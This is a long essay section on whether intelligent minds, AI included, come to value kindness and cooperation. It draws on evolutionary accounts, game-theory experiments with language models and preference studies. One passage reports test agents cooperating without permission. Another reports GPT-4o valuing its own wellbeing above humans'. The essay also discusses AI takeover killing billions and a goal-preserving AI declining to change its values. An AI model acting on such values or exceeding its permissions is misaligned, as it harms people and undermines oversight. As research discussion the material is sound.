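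In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes replies with a comparison between tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta because they look similar, but after one bite the child has separate feelings about each. Likewise, a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but would soon learn that other people's hugs don't feel like anything to it. Byrnes therefore thinks that lasting empathy requires some specific evolved mechanism to stop the brain from correcting the mistake.

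Byrnes concedes that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others will always overlap, since both use the same idea of tofu whoever is eating it. He also concedes that evolution may have built empathy partly from that overlap. But understanding a feeling is different from sharing it. A torturer can use an accurate idea of his victim's pain to make it worse. One reader of the post describes chuckling while imagining an opponent's dismay after a surprise comeback in a game.

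Another reader suggests that empathy might last in very social animals, whose young do better when those around them are well. Byrnes answers that people readily drop habits that stop being useful. He gives the example that he was forbidden to drive as a child, but drove without hesitation once he was old enough.

Byrnes's argument is stronger for a mind that keeps learning from its own rewards. But the correction he describes requires experience, so a mind that stopped learning early could keep the mistake. If lasting empathy does need its own mechanism, selection had to favour that mechanism, and caring about others would again have been useful mostly when they were relatives or allies.

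### Concern that selection doesn't explain

Many people nevertheless care about beings who can do nothing for them. Buchanan and Powell call this the "inclusivist anomaly" in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They point to laws against cruelty to animals, the belief that moral rules apply equally to every race and sex, human rights, and spending on severely disabled people who may never contribute to the economy. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of people worldwide said they had helped a stranger.

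Early humans who refused to exploit animals would have gone short of meat, skins and labour, and groups that respected everyone's rights would have been vulnerable to groups that didn't. Buchanan and Powell therefore reject the idea that concern for animals and for all people evolved because it was useful, and they consider several other explanations.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that wide concern has become prudent, because the poor and oppressed now have the technology to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell answer that farm animals can't retaliate, and that most of the harm from mistreating the worst-off people falls on those people themselves. They are even more skeptical of the idea that generosity attracts mates as a peacock's tail does, since nobody has shown that it brings enough mates to outweigh its disadvantages.

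Wide moral concern might instead be a by-product of other abilities. But humans had empathy, rules and the ability to reason for tens of thousands of years, probably much longer, before many of them extended their concern this widely. A by-product should have appeared sooner, unless some later change was needed to bring it out, and nobody has identified one. Perhaps photographs of distant suffering now trigger an empathy that evolved for neighbours. Buchanan and Powell cite the Rwandan genocide as evidence against this, because people there killed victims within arm's reach, many of them their own neighbours.

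Darwin thought that reason led people to extend their sympathy to strangers in their own nation. After that, he wrote, only "an artificial barrier" kept them from sympathizing with all nations. Buchanan and Powell think this explains why wide concern is possible but not why some societies developed it and others didn't.

In their own explanation, Buchanan and Powell compare human hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop, because armour takes energy and slows them down. They propose that human hostility develops in a similar way, except that it comes in degrees. People grow up more hostile where they detect signs of danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Where those signs are missing, people can safely be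 more open, and groups that could respond either way would have gained from trade, alliances and marriage with outsiders.

Some evidence supports this. When experimenters let people divide money with an anonymous stranger, those from societies with developed markets were much more likely to offer a fair share. Distrust of outsiders is also more common where there is more infectious disease. But these are correlations, and societies with markets and little disease differ from others in many ways.

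Buchanan and Powell think wide concern requires safety, institutions that reward peaceful dealings with strangers, and cultural changes such as better moral reasoning and the habit of seeing things from another's side. They call wide concern a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. It can shrink when those conditions disappear, or when leaders convince people that they have. In *Our Moral Fate*, an interview with Philip Laughlin, Buchanan says that past moral progress was "a matter of sheer luck", because nobody was trying to create the social conditions that made it possible.

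This implies that humans aren't doomed to be tribal, but it offers less hope of convergence. A rich, safe civilization of other minds would meet the first condition, but safety can bring out wide concern only in minds that have the capacity for it. The cultural changes may also have been accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian belief in the equality of souls played a real part in ending slavery, and they doubt that humans would have ended it whatever path history had taken. They wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves.

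### The dispute over slight kindness

Soares presents the general view in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), where "cosmopolitan" means wanting all sentient beings to flourish, however strange they are. In his parable, the drones of an alien Ant Queen tell humans that they would love to kill everyone and take their resources, but will trade because humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether sentient life doesn't naturally respect other sentient life, the drones reply that this is just something about humans. Soares's point is that a value's generosity towards other minds doesn't make it more persuasive to them. He says he is stating his position, not arguing for it.

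The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that point in the discussion that followed but disputed a related claim, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. He argues that humans care at least slightly about what weaker and even powerless creatures want, and since humans are the only case we have observed, we should expect other minds to do the same fairly often. Very slight concern might be enough, because a powerful AI could spare humanity with a tiny fraction of its resources. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

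Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, including our ancestors' need to trade favours, their inability to calculate kinship, their use of empathy to predict others, and religion. Christiano thinks this list supports his own view, because if many separate things make a species kinder, other species will probably have some of them, or others with the same effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such accidents, and each happens independently to half of all species. If each adds a little kindness, 89% of species will have between three and seven of them, and fewer than one in 1,000 will have none. If kindness needs all ten, fewer than one in 1,000 species will be kind. Christiano sees no sign that the accidents work only in combination. But the example assumes that they are independent, and minds that never evolved in social groups might lack nearly all of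 them at once. For AI, Christiano answers that training supplies its own reasons for kindness.

Soares's main reply is that "caring about what weak creatures want" could mean many different things. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or reshape them into creatures that were easier to satisfy. He also doubts that humans have the trait Christiano describes. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilization, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano thinks most people who wanted to help would notice if the aliens hated the help, and would try something else. Soares's view shifted slightly during the exchange, and he came to give at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans around, though perhaps in a form they wouldn't have chosen.

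Oliver Habryka objected that this kind of concern would not survive once a mind examined its values and pursued them with enormous power. He expects that, on reflection, he would give no special weight to existing creatures when he could create others that seemed better. Christiano replied that this is a prediction about humans, and that most people would doubt it. Another participant said that he liked chickens and wished them well, but wouldn't mind a future without any.

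Both sides argue from one species, humans, and disagree about what it shows. People care about animals, but they farm billions of them in conditions they would find horrifying for a pet. Christiano's case is stronger as an argument against near-certainty that an AI won't care about humans, because nobody knows enough about how minds come to care to put the chance close to zero, but it is much weaker as a reason to expect decent treatment. One participant asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human enjoyment of power over others, and Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want.

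Even if Christiano is right, such slight kindness would affect the humans alive at the time and little else. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that set aside a billionth of the Sun's output could leave the planet as it is. Christiano thinks nobody would have to die at that level, though at a trillionth people might survive only as stored records. The AI would use the rest of the Sun's output, and that of every other star it reached, for whatever it wanted most.

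## What training gives artificial minds

Christiano thinks that training gives an AI its own reasons to be kind, whatever accidents shaped our ancestors. Whether it does depends on how training works. Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network goes through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly predicting the next word. An algorithm called *gradient descent* slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but has no settled character. In *post-training*, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of response that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

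### How training differs from natural selection

Natural selection can't correct an animal's individual decisions, so it shapes what the animal wants. Gradient descent corrects a network after every word by adjusting the machinery that produced it, so it can make the network behave helpfully without giving it a want behind that behaviour. Training might still produce such a want if one general tendency gives good answers in more situations than thousands of separate habits would. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to natural selection, because the network may take hundreds of steps before it gets a score. Valuing useful intermediate steps for their own sake could then help the network, as valuing the opening of boxes helped Singh and colleagues' agents.

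Our ancestors also had wants long before they could plan. A language model learns about planning, trade and game theory during pretraining, before reinforcement learning rewards it for achieving anything. By the time it is rewarded for helping, it may already be able to work out why helping is useful. This makes it more like the far-sighted agent in the tool-making example, which gained nothing from liking the work. Models plan imperfectly, so some tastes could still help them, but probably fewer than helped animals.

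Most of the conditions that made cooperation benefit animals are also missing from training. During pretraining the network has no partners, so nobody can return its favours or refuse to. Post-training adds raters, but they see only the answer and not what produced it, whereas Frank's partners can see a blush. As a result, a network that cares about people and one that only produces caring answers will get the same score. Developers could instead train many agents together, so that each depended on the others' help. A taste for helping might then spread as it can among animals, but developers don't usually make chatbots this way.

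A drive to investigate would be useless in pretraining, because the network doesn't choose its training text. Later, when it learns to search the web or run code, looking things up helps it finish tasks, so training rewards investigation as a means to that end. Developers can also add an intrinsic reward for novelty, but a language model can sound curious without one, because its training text includes so much writing by curious people.

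### Copying from human text

To predict human writing well, a network has to work out what people would say next, so it acquires a humanlike manner whether or not that manner is useful to it. If language models inherit this likeness from human writing, they should resemble one another even in ways that have nothing to do with intelligence.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers for one answer where many were equally good. When the request was for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". Most models named ketchup as a condiment, and 91% of the other answers were "mustard". Agreement among models therefore doesn't show that intelligence itself leads to the same answer. The models that conformed most were heavily post-trained assistants from major developers, so post-training probably makes models more alike, perhaps because developers want similar assistants.

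The models' curiosity also resembles that of particular people. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) used questions from Yahoo! Answers to compare how models and people in different countries express curiosity. The models understated the differences between cultures and most closely matched people in Western countries. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports a similar Western bias in models' moral judgments. Copying easily explains the Western bias in curiosity, whereas a curiosity that all intelligent minds developed for themselves would have no reason to be Western.

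An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, argues that superintelligence descended from language models will probably be benevolent, both because complex systems tend towards cooperation and because models trained on human writing carry human values deep in their structure. The second reason could be right even if the first is wrong, but it would show that these models inherit human values, not that intelligent beings converge on them.

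The best evidence of convergence would be learners that were trained in many different worlds, without human writing, and still came to value company or discovery for their own sake. With language models, researchers could remove as much friendship and curiosity as possible from the training text and see whether the models still developed those traits. They could also look for values that many models share but their training text lacks. Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions is easier and shows the stage at which a trait appears.

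### Reasoning models and the common fund

The forum essay lists findings that would change its author's mind, including evidence that artificial systems defect more as they become more intelligent. Two studies from 2025 seem at first to provide this evidence.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its points or gives them to a common fund, which doubles them and divides them equally. Every point given returns half a point to each player, so the giver loses half a point while the group gains one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, gave in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it work through five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it gave in a third of trials. The model wrote the steps itself,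 and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

The researchers then compared models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its Thinking version | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
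| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the difference was very small for Claude and very large for Gemini. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model cooperates.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play for ten rounds, without telling them how many there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners because it gave less. GPT-4o gave less as the game went on and o1 gave somewhat more, but groups with two of each still ended with less than half of the players cooperating.

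In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents received 20 tokens, chose how many to contribute, and decided whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning stage, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment this one was based on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. o1-mini contributed a quarter or less of its tokens 69% of the time, which the non-reasoning models never did.

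More reasoning didn't always reduce giving. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though its contributions at the high setting varied widely and its earnings were the lowest of any model tested. GPT-4o's agents enforced cooperation only with rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who found that various social norms can emerge when language-model agents interact repeatedly and selection acts over generations.

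The drop in cooperation might come from the models treating the game as a problem with a correct answer. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the textbook answer to a one-shot public goods game is to keep everything. If so, the models learned both selfishness and generosity from human writing, and reasoning changed which of the two they used. Neither would then show what intelligent minds come to value on their own.

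### Large differences in cooperation

Newer models have become alike in strategic skill but not in cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their scores for coordinating with a partner ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Over successive versions, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. If intelligence led to cooperation, these rates shouldn't have moved in opposite directions.

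Some of the range may come from the design of Affonso's experiment. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do.

Affonso also looked at the tenth and last round, when a player who cooperates only to gain later has no reason to continue. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Affonso interprets this as cooperation valued for its own sake, but he allows that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

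Habit would produce the same result. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. If about 60% of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, this habit alone would produce about 57% cooperation in the tenth. So the model might have been playing something close to tit-for-tat without considering that the game was ending. That would still rule out cooperation for future gain, but it wouldn't show that the model cared about its partner. The model also gave up only points in a game, which may not matter to it.

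Other experiments have also found cooperation that looks like a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which a group risks losing its savings unless its members contribute enough to prevent a disaster. Most of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk, even when the risk was zero and contributing protected nobody. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing move by move, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

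The same model can look generous in one experiment and selfish in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the biggest giver in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and it cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). In Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in three of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but contributed 14 of 20 tokens to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' common fund. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model's behavior in a particular game with particular instructions and can't be treated as a measure of its character.

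### What post-training changes

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small models: the base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. In some runs they could see the last two rounds, and in others the last 40.

In the donation game, each of three players could pay to benefit the other two. With 40 rounds visible, base models gave about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models about 14% and fully trained models about 10%. Post-training seems to have made these models much less cooperative, but the base models may have been choosing almost at random, since they gave just as often when the benefit to the others was barely greater than the cost as when it was more than twice the cost. In most of the other games, including a public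 goods game, post-trained models cut their cooperation more sharply than base models as it became less rewarding. Post-training may have taught the models, among other things, to pay attention to the payoffs.

Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two also reduced cooperation, by about one percentage point on average in base models, eight in fine-tuned models and 11 in fully trained ones. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw no past rounds and 25% when it saw 80, while three other models cooperated almost every time however many they saw.

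Alger and Weibull's theorem implies that if individuals met only their own copies, evolution would favour giving at every payoff in Liu and colleagues' donation game. The models in that game mostly refused to give to their own copies, but they had not evolved in such a population. Being paired with a copy doesn't make a mind cooperate unless the pairing affects its behaviour through its history or its reasoning.

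AI agents can cooperate when it helps them complete a task. In an August 2026 account, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described test agents that did this without permission. There is much less evidence that AI agents value one another, and the strongest hint comes from studies that ask models to choose between outcomes.

### Preferences that grow alike with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict each model's choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

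P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a given point. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

In "Utility Engineering", Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted scores to each model's choices. The scores predicted the choices of more capable models better, and the largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The scores of more capable models were also more alike, even across developers. This is the most direct evidence that the values of artificial minds converge as the minds become more capable, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data.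 A larger network trained on much the same text may reproduce the values in it more faithfully.

Measurement noise could also explain some of the trend. Small models answer less consistently, which makes their preferences look less alike than they are. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.9, but half the variation in each model's measured scores is noise. Their measured scores would have a correlation of only 0.45. If more capable models had the same underlying correlation but answered with almost no noise, their measured correlation would be close to 0.9.

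The models' values weren't always good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It also ranked the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. This ranking might reflect a kind of regard for other machines, or come from stories about machines that are loyal to each other.

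The strongest criticism of the method is that a consistent ranking may be unrelated to what a model tries to achieve. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) confirmed that seven newer models had consistent rankings, which predicted about 94% of choices that hadn't been used to calculate them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

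Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When explicitly asked for effort, the models produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without that request. The models did worse when the prize would fund something harmful. If a person claimed to care deeply about a cause but worked no harder for it, we would doubt the claim, though some people might do their best whatever the prize.

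Results on scale are mixed too. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared three sizes of model in each of three families and found no systematic link between size and views on limiting rights. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found almost no correlation between the choices of three models of different sizes in tasks such as picking travel destinations. Models therefore don't become more alike in every preference as they become more capable.

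### Boredom and free time

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoided one weakness of Mazeika and colleagues' method by making 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of writing. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

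Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need boredom, but today's models behave as if they get bored. Wang and colleagues find this surprising because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But people often complain about tedious work in writing, so models could have learned the aversion from human text. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no base models for comparison. If the aversion comes from human text, machines can inherit humanlike tastes that their developers never intended.

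Models also agreed about which questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The correlation between two models' rankings was typically about 0.79 for types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for work from different industries.

When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, 84% of 400 essays were contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. When the models had tools and free time instead, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. According to Wang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap between what models say and what they do, with models agreeing almost perfectly about their stated values but often not acting on them. Copying would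 produce this gap if models learned how people talk about values more reliably than they learned to act on them.

The free-time sessions are some of the best evidence so far that models investigate things without a task. More capable models used their tools more and covered more topics. But the models were still responding to an instruction to do whatever they liked, and human writing contains many ideas about what a clever machine would do with free time. Each session also lasted at most ten turns, too short to show whether a model would keep investigating something because it wanted the answer.

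Other studies measure curiosity in models' behaviour. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) counts the questions models ask in conversation and links curious ones to richer replies from people. A model could ask such questions because people respond well to them. Borah and colleagues fine-tuned models to bring their expressions of curiosity up to 50% closer to people's, so at least the outward signs of curiosity are easy to change. The title finding of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) suggests that models don't simply reproduce human curiosity when directing their own learning.

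### Training the same model again

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that kindness and true friendship would reliably reappear if primate evolution were rerun. Nobody can rerun evolution, but developers can train the same network twice from different random starting numbers, called *seeds*.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such networks differed in their predictions of the next word. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged. The larger networks slowly converged again, but the smaller ones did not. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale internal structure in four small models trained from different seeds, with some unexplained differences. Large networks trained on the same text therefore seem to end up similar,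 but the similarity comes from the shared text, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' guess about why preferences grow alike.

Models that predict words similarly may still differ in character after post-training, and researchers seldom check whether they do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of how training shapes models' values, explains that most of its results come from a single model because retraining costs much more than testing. One exception is *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), which repeated a change to a model's response style with three random seeds. All three runs also made the model's answers more stereotyped, but the increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points depending on the seed.

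Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which could strengthen a slight trait over generations until it dominated. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this by training models on documents from earlier models that had traits such as "bliss" or a tendency to misbehave. The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and in the examples where it did, using more documents usually stopped the growth. So slight kindness in one generation of models probably wouldn't become strong just because the next generation learned from its writing, although the trials didn't test kindness.

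## Whether such values survive reflection, self-modification and competition

A mind that can rewrite its own code can change the values that training gave it. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect such a mind to protect its goals, because it can judge a proposed change to its values only by its current values.

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It considers redesigning itself to pursue happiness, and correctly predicts that it would then be happy and never want to change back. It declines because it also predicts that its future self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. Humans reason the same way, and would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes even if they knew they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

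The same reasoning applies to better values. A mind that wanted friends for their own sake would see that it would make fewer friends without that desire, so it would keep the desire.

### Having a drive and endorsing it

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of the value of information, which would serve the same purpose more efficiently. The AI would be giving up something it wanted for its own sake, but this need not conflict with goal preservation, because a mind can have a drive without endorsing it. A smoker who craves cigarettes might gladly take a pill that ended the craving, while few parents would take a pill that ended their love for their children.

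Suppose a mind spends 60 hours on medical research, which achieves 60 units of good, and its curiosity makes it spend another 40 hours on useless puzzles. Without the curiosity, it would spend those 40 hours on research too and achieve another 20 units. If it judges the change only by medical results, the total rises from 60 to 80, so it gives up its curiosity. If it also counts each hour of puzzle-solving as worth 1 unit in itself, the total falls from 100 to 80, so it stays curious.

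Goal preservation therefore protects the values a mind uses to judge changes to itself, and a drive may not be one of those values. Humans usually do value curiosity in this way. They enjoy finding things out, approve of that enjoyment, and may even feel fond of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each of these reactions needs its own machinery in the brain, so training could give a machine the urge to investigate without the approval.

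They also give an example of a useless drive that would survive. They imagine an AI that wants 200 strange things, including code that uses memory elegantly, a drive that once served a goal the AI has since outgrown. The AI adds up how well an outcome satisfies all 200 wants and acts to get the highest total. It would keep the drive for elegant code because removing it would lower the total.

It is hard to tell whether a current language model's curiosity is of this kind, because models' behavior often doesn't match their stated values.

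### Whether reflection makes minds more alike

Many people become kinder as they learn more and think harder about how to live. If wisdom itself caused this, other minds should also become kinder as they grew wiser, whatever values they started with. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that this happens to at least some humans, but explains it by their second-order preferences, meaning what they want to want. Many humans wish they were more generous, so reflection tends to make them more generous. An AI's second-order preferences would come from its training and could be just as strange as its other wants, and a mind that wished it were more ruthless would become more ruthless on reflection.

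Some philosophers see history as evidence that reflection leads people to the same values. Michael Huemer argues that different cultures have converged on liberal values because people came to recognize that those values are objectively correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the trend without moral facts, arguing that many people support liberal values out of self-interest and that richer societies suppress violence and make it easier for people to empathize with one another. If he is right, a species without much empathy would not come to hold liberal values just by becoming rich and well educated.

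*Dialogue* is an online exchange about whether capable minds naturally arrive at a concept of the good. One participant argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. But post-training and similarity inherited from humans would produce much the same behaviour. A mind can also understand goodness without caring about it, as the torturer in Byrnes's example understands pain.

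In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how much moral agreement to expect even in a future where people have superintelligent advisers and no disaster has closed off the best outcomes. They doubt that most people with power would both arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

They don't think today's agreement is good evidence of agreement later. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to their final values, which differ. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might want to fill the universe with minds that feel uniform bliss and want almost nothing,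 which the second might consider a terrible waste.

Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the church's president announced a revelation after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could still move far apart. Two people who set out from the same place will be close together after each walks ten metres, but could be 200 miles apart after each walks 100 miles.

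Superintelligent advice might not help much, since people can choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true:

- If there are moral facts, they may be very different from what people want. People might avoid learning them, or learn them and not care.
- If there are none, each person's reflection starts from their own intuitions and follows their own rules about which arguments count. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters would have to choose the best kind from a vast range of possible experiences, and nothing would lead them to the same choice.

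MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be. In his earlier book *What We Owe The Future*, he put it at under 1%.

However, Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking whether the future will achieve most of the value it could. This is a very high standard, and they think small disagreements could prevent the future from meeting it. A partly good future needs much less agreement. Two minds that both valued company might never agree on the best kind, but each could still prefer the other's society to an empty galaxy. This shared interest would come from similar starting points, since reflection doesn't seem to produce it in minds that lack it.

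### Losing ground to those who only grow

A mind that keeps its values also needs enough resources to act on them. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its earnings on concerts. After a century, the first group is about 2.6 times as rich as the second, and after 1,000 years about 14,000 times as rich. The concert-goers also become far richer, so they are worse off only if the other group can outbid them for something they need or take it by force.

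Settling space could create that situation, because the number of stars within reach is limited. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Most seeds are lost on the way, and the first to reach a star keeps it. If each colony at the leading edge produced more than one surviving colony on average, some could give up part of that increase to move outward slightly faster, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until each colony there leaves only one surviving successor on average and nobody can sustain a higher speed.

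An invented example shows how a small delay can leave colonies far behind their competitors. Suppose stars are 50 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. A colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years, so after 100 years it can launch about 1,000 seeds. The journey takes another 100 years, so the settlers advance 50 light-years every 200 years. Colonies that love music set aside half their resources for concerts before they launch, so they need one more doubling and advance 50 light-years every 210 years. After a million years, they are nearly 12,000 light-years behind, and every star they reach near the frontier is already taken.

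Hanson's result requires that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached. The process must also last long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations. In the invented example, the faster settlers go through 5,000 generations in a million years. Probes that flew straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few, so there would be much less opportunity for selection.

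Hanson's model still predicts that the frontier will leave behind large regions with few inhabitants and a lot of unused resources, because it selects colonists who are in a hurry to move on. Slower settlers who wanted a quiet life might be able to use what was left.

### Rivals that want to burn the galaxy

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is a wasteful race in which everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody dares to. The racers can solve this by making and keeping an agreement. The other is a rival whose values give it an advantage.

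Good values need not be a disadvantage in competition, because an agent that holds them can usually copy a rival's methods. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can gather resources in the same way as one that wants to fill it with paperclips, and they differ only in how they eventually use those resources. Carlsmith calls the idea that this copying always works the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It fails against what he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The other two agents wouldn't, because both want to use the galaxy for something. They also couldn't persuade the locust to stop, because it wants to consume resources.

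Other values can also put agents at a competitive disadvantage. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, need to protect fragile humans, or spend resources to ensure that their descendants share their values. Carlsmith also suggests that agents may gain an advantage by valuing useful things for their own sake, so selection would favour values more like the locust's. Evolution gave animals a taste for exploration and company in much the same way, but competition over growth might instead produce a taste for growth itself.

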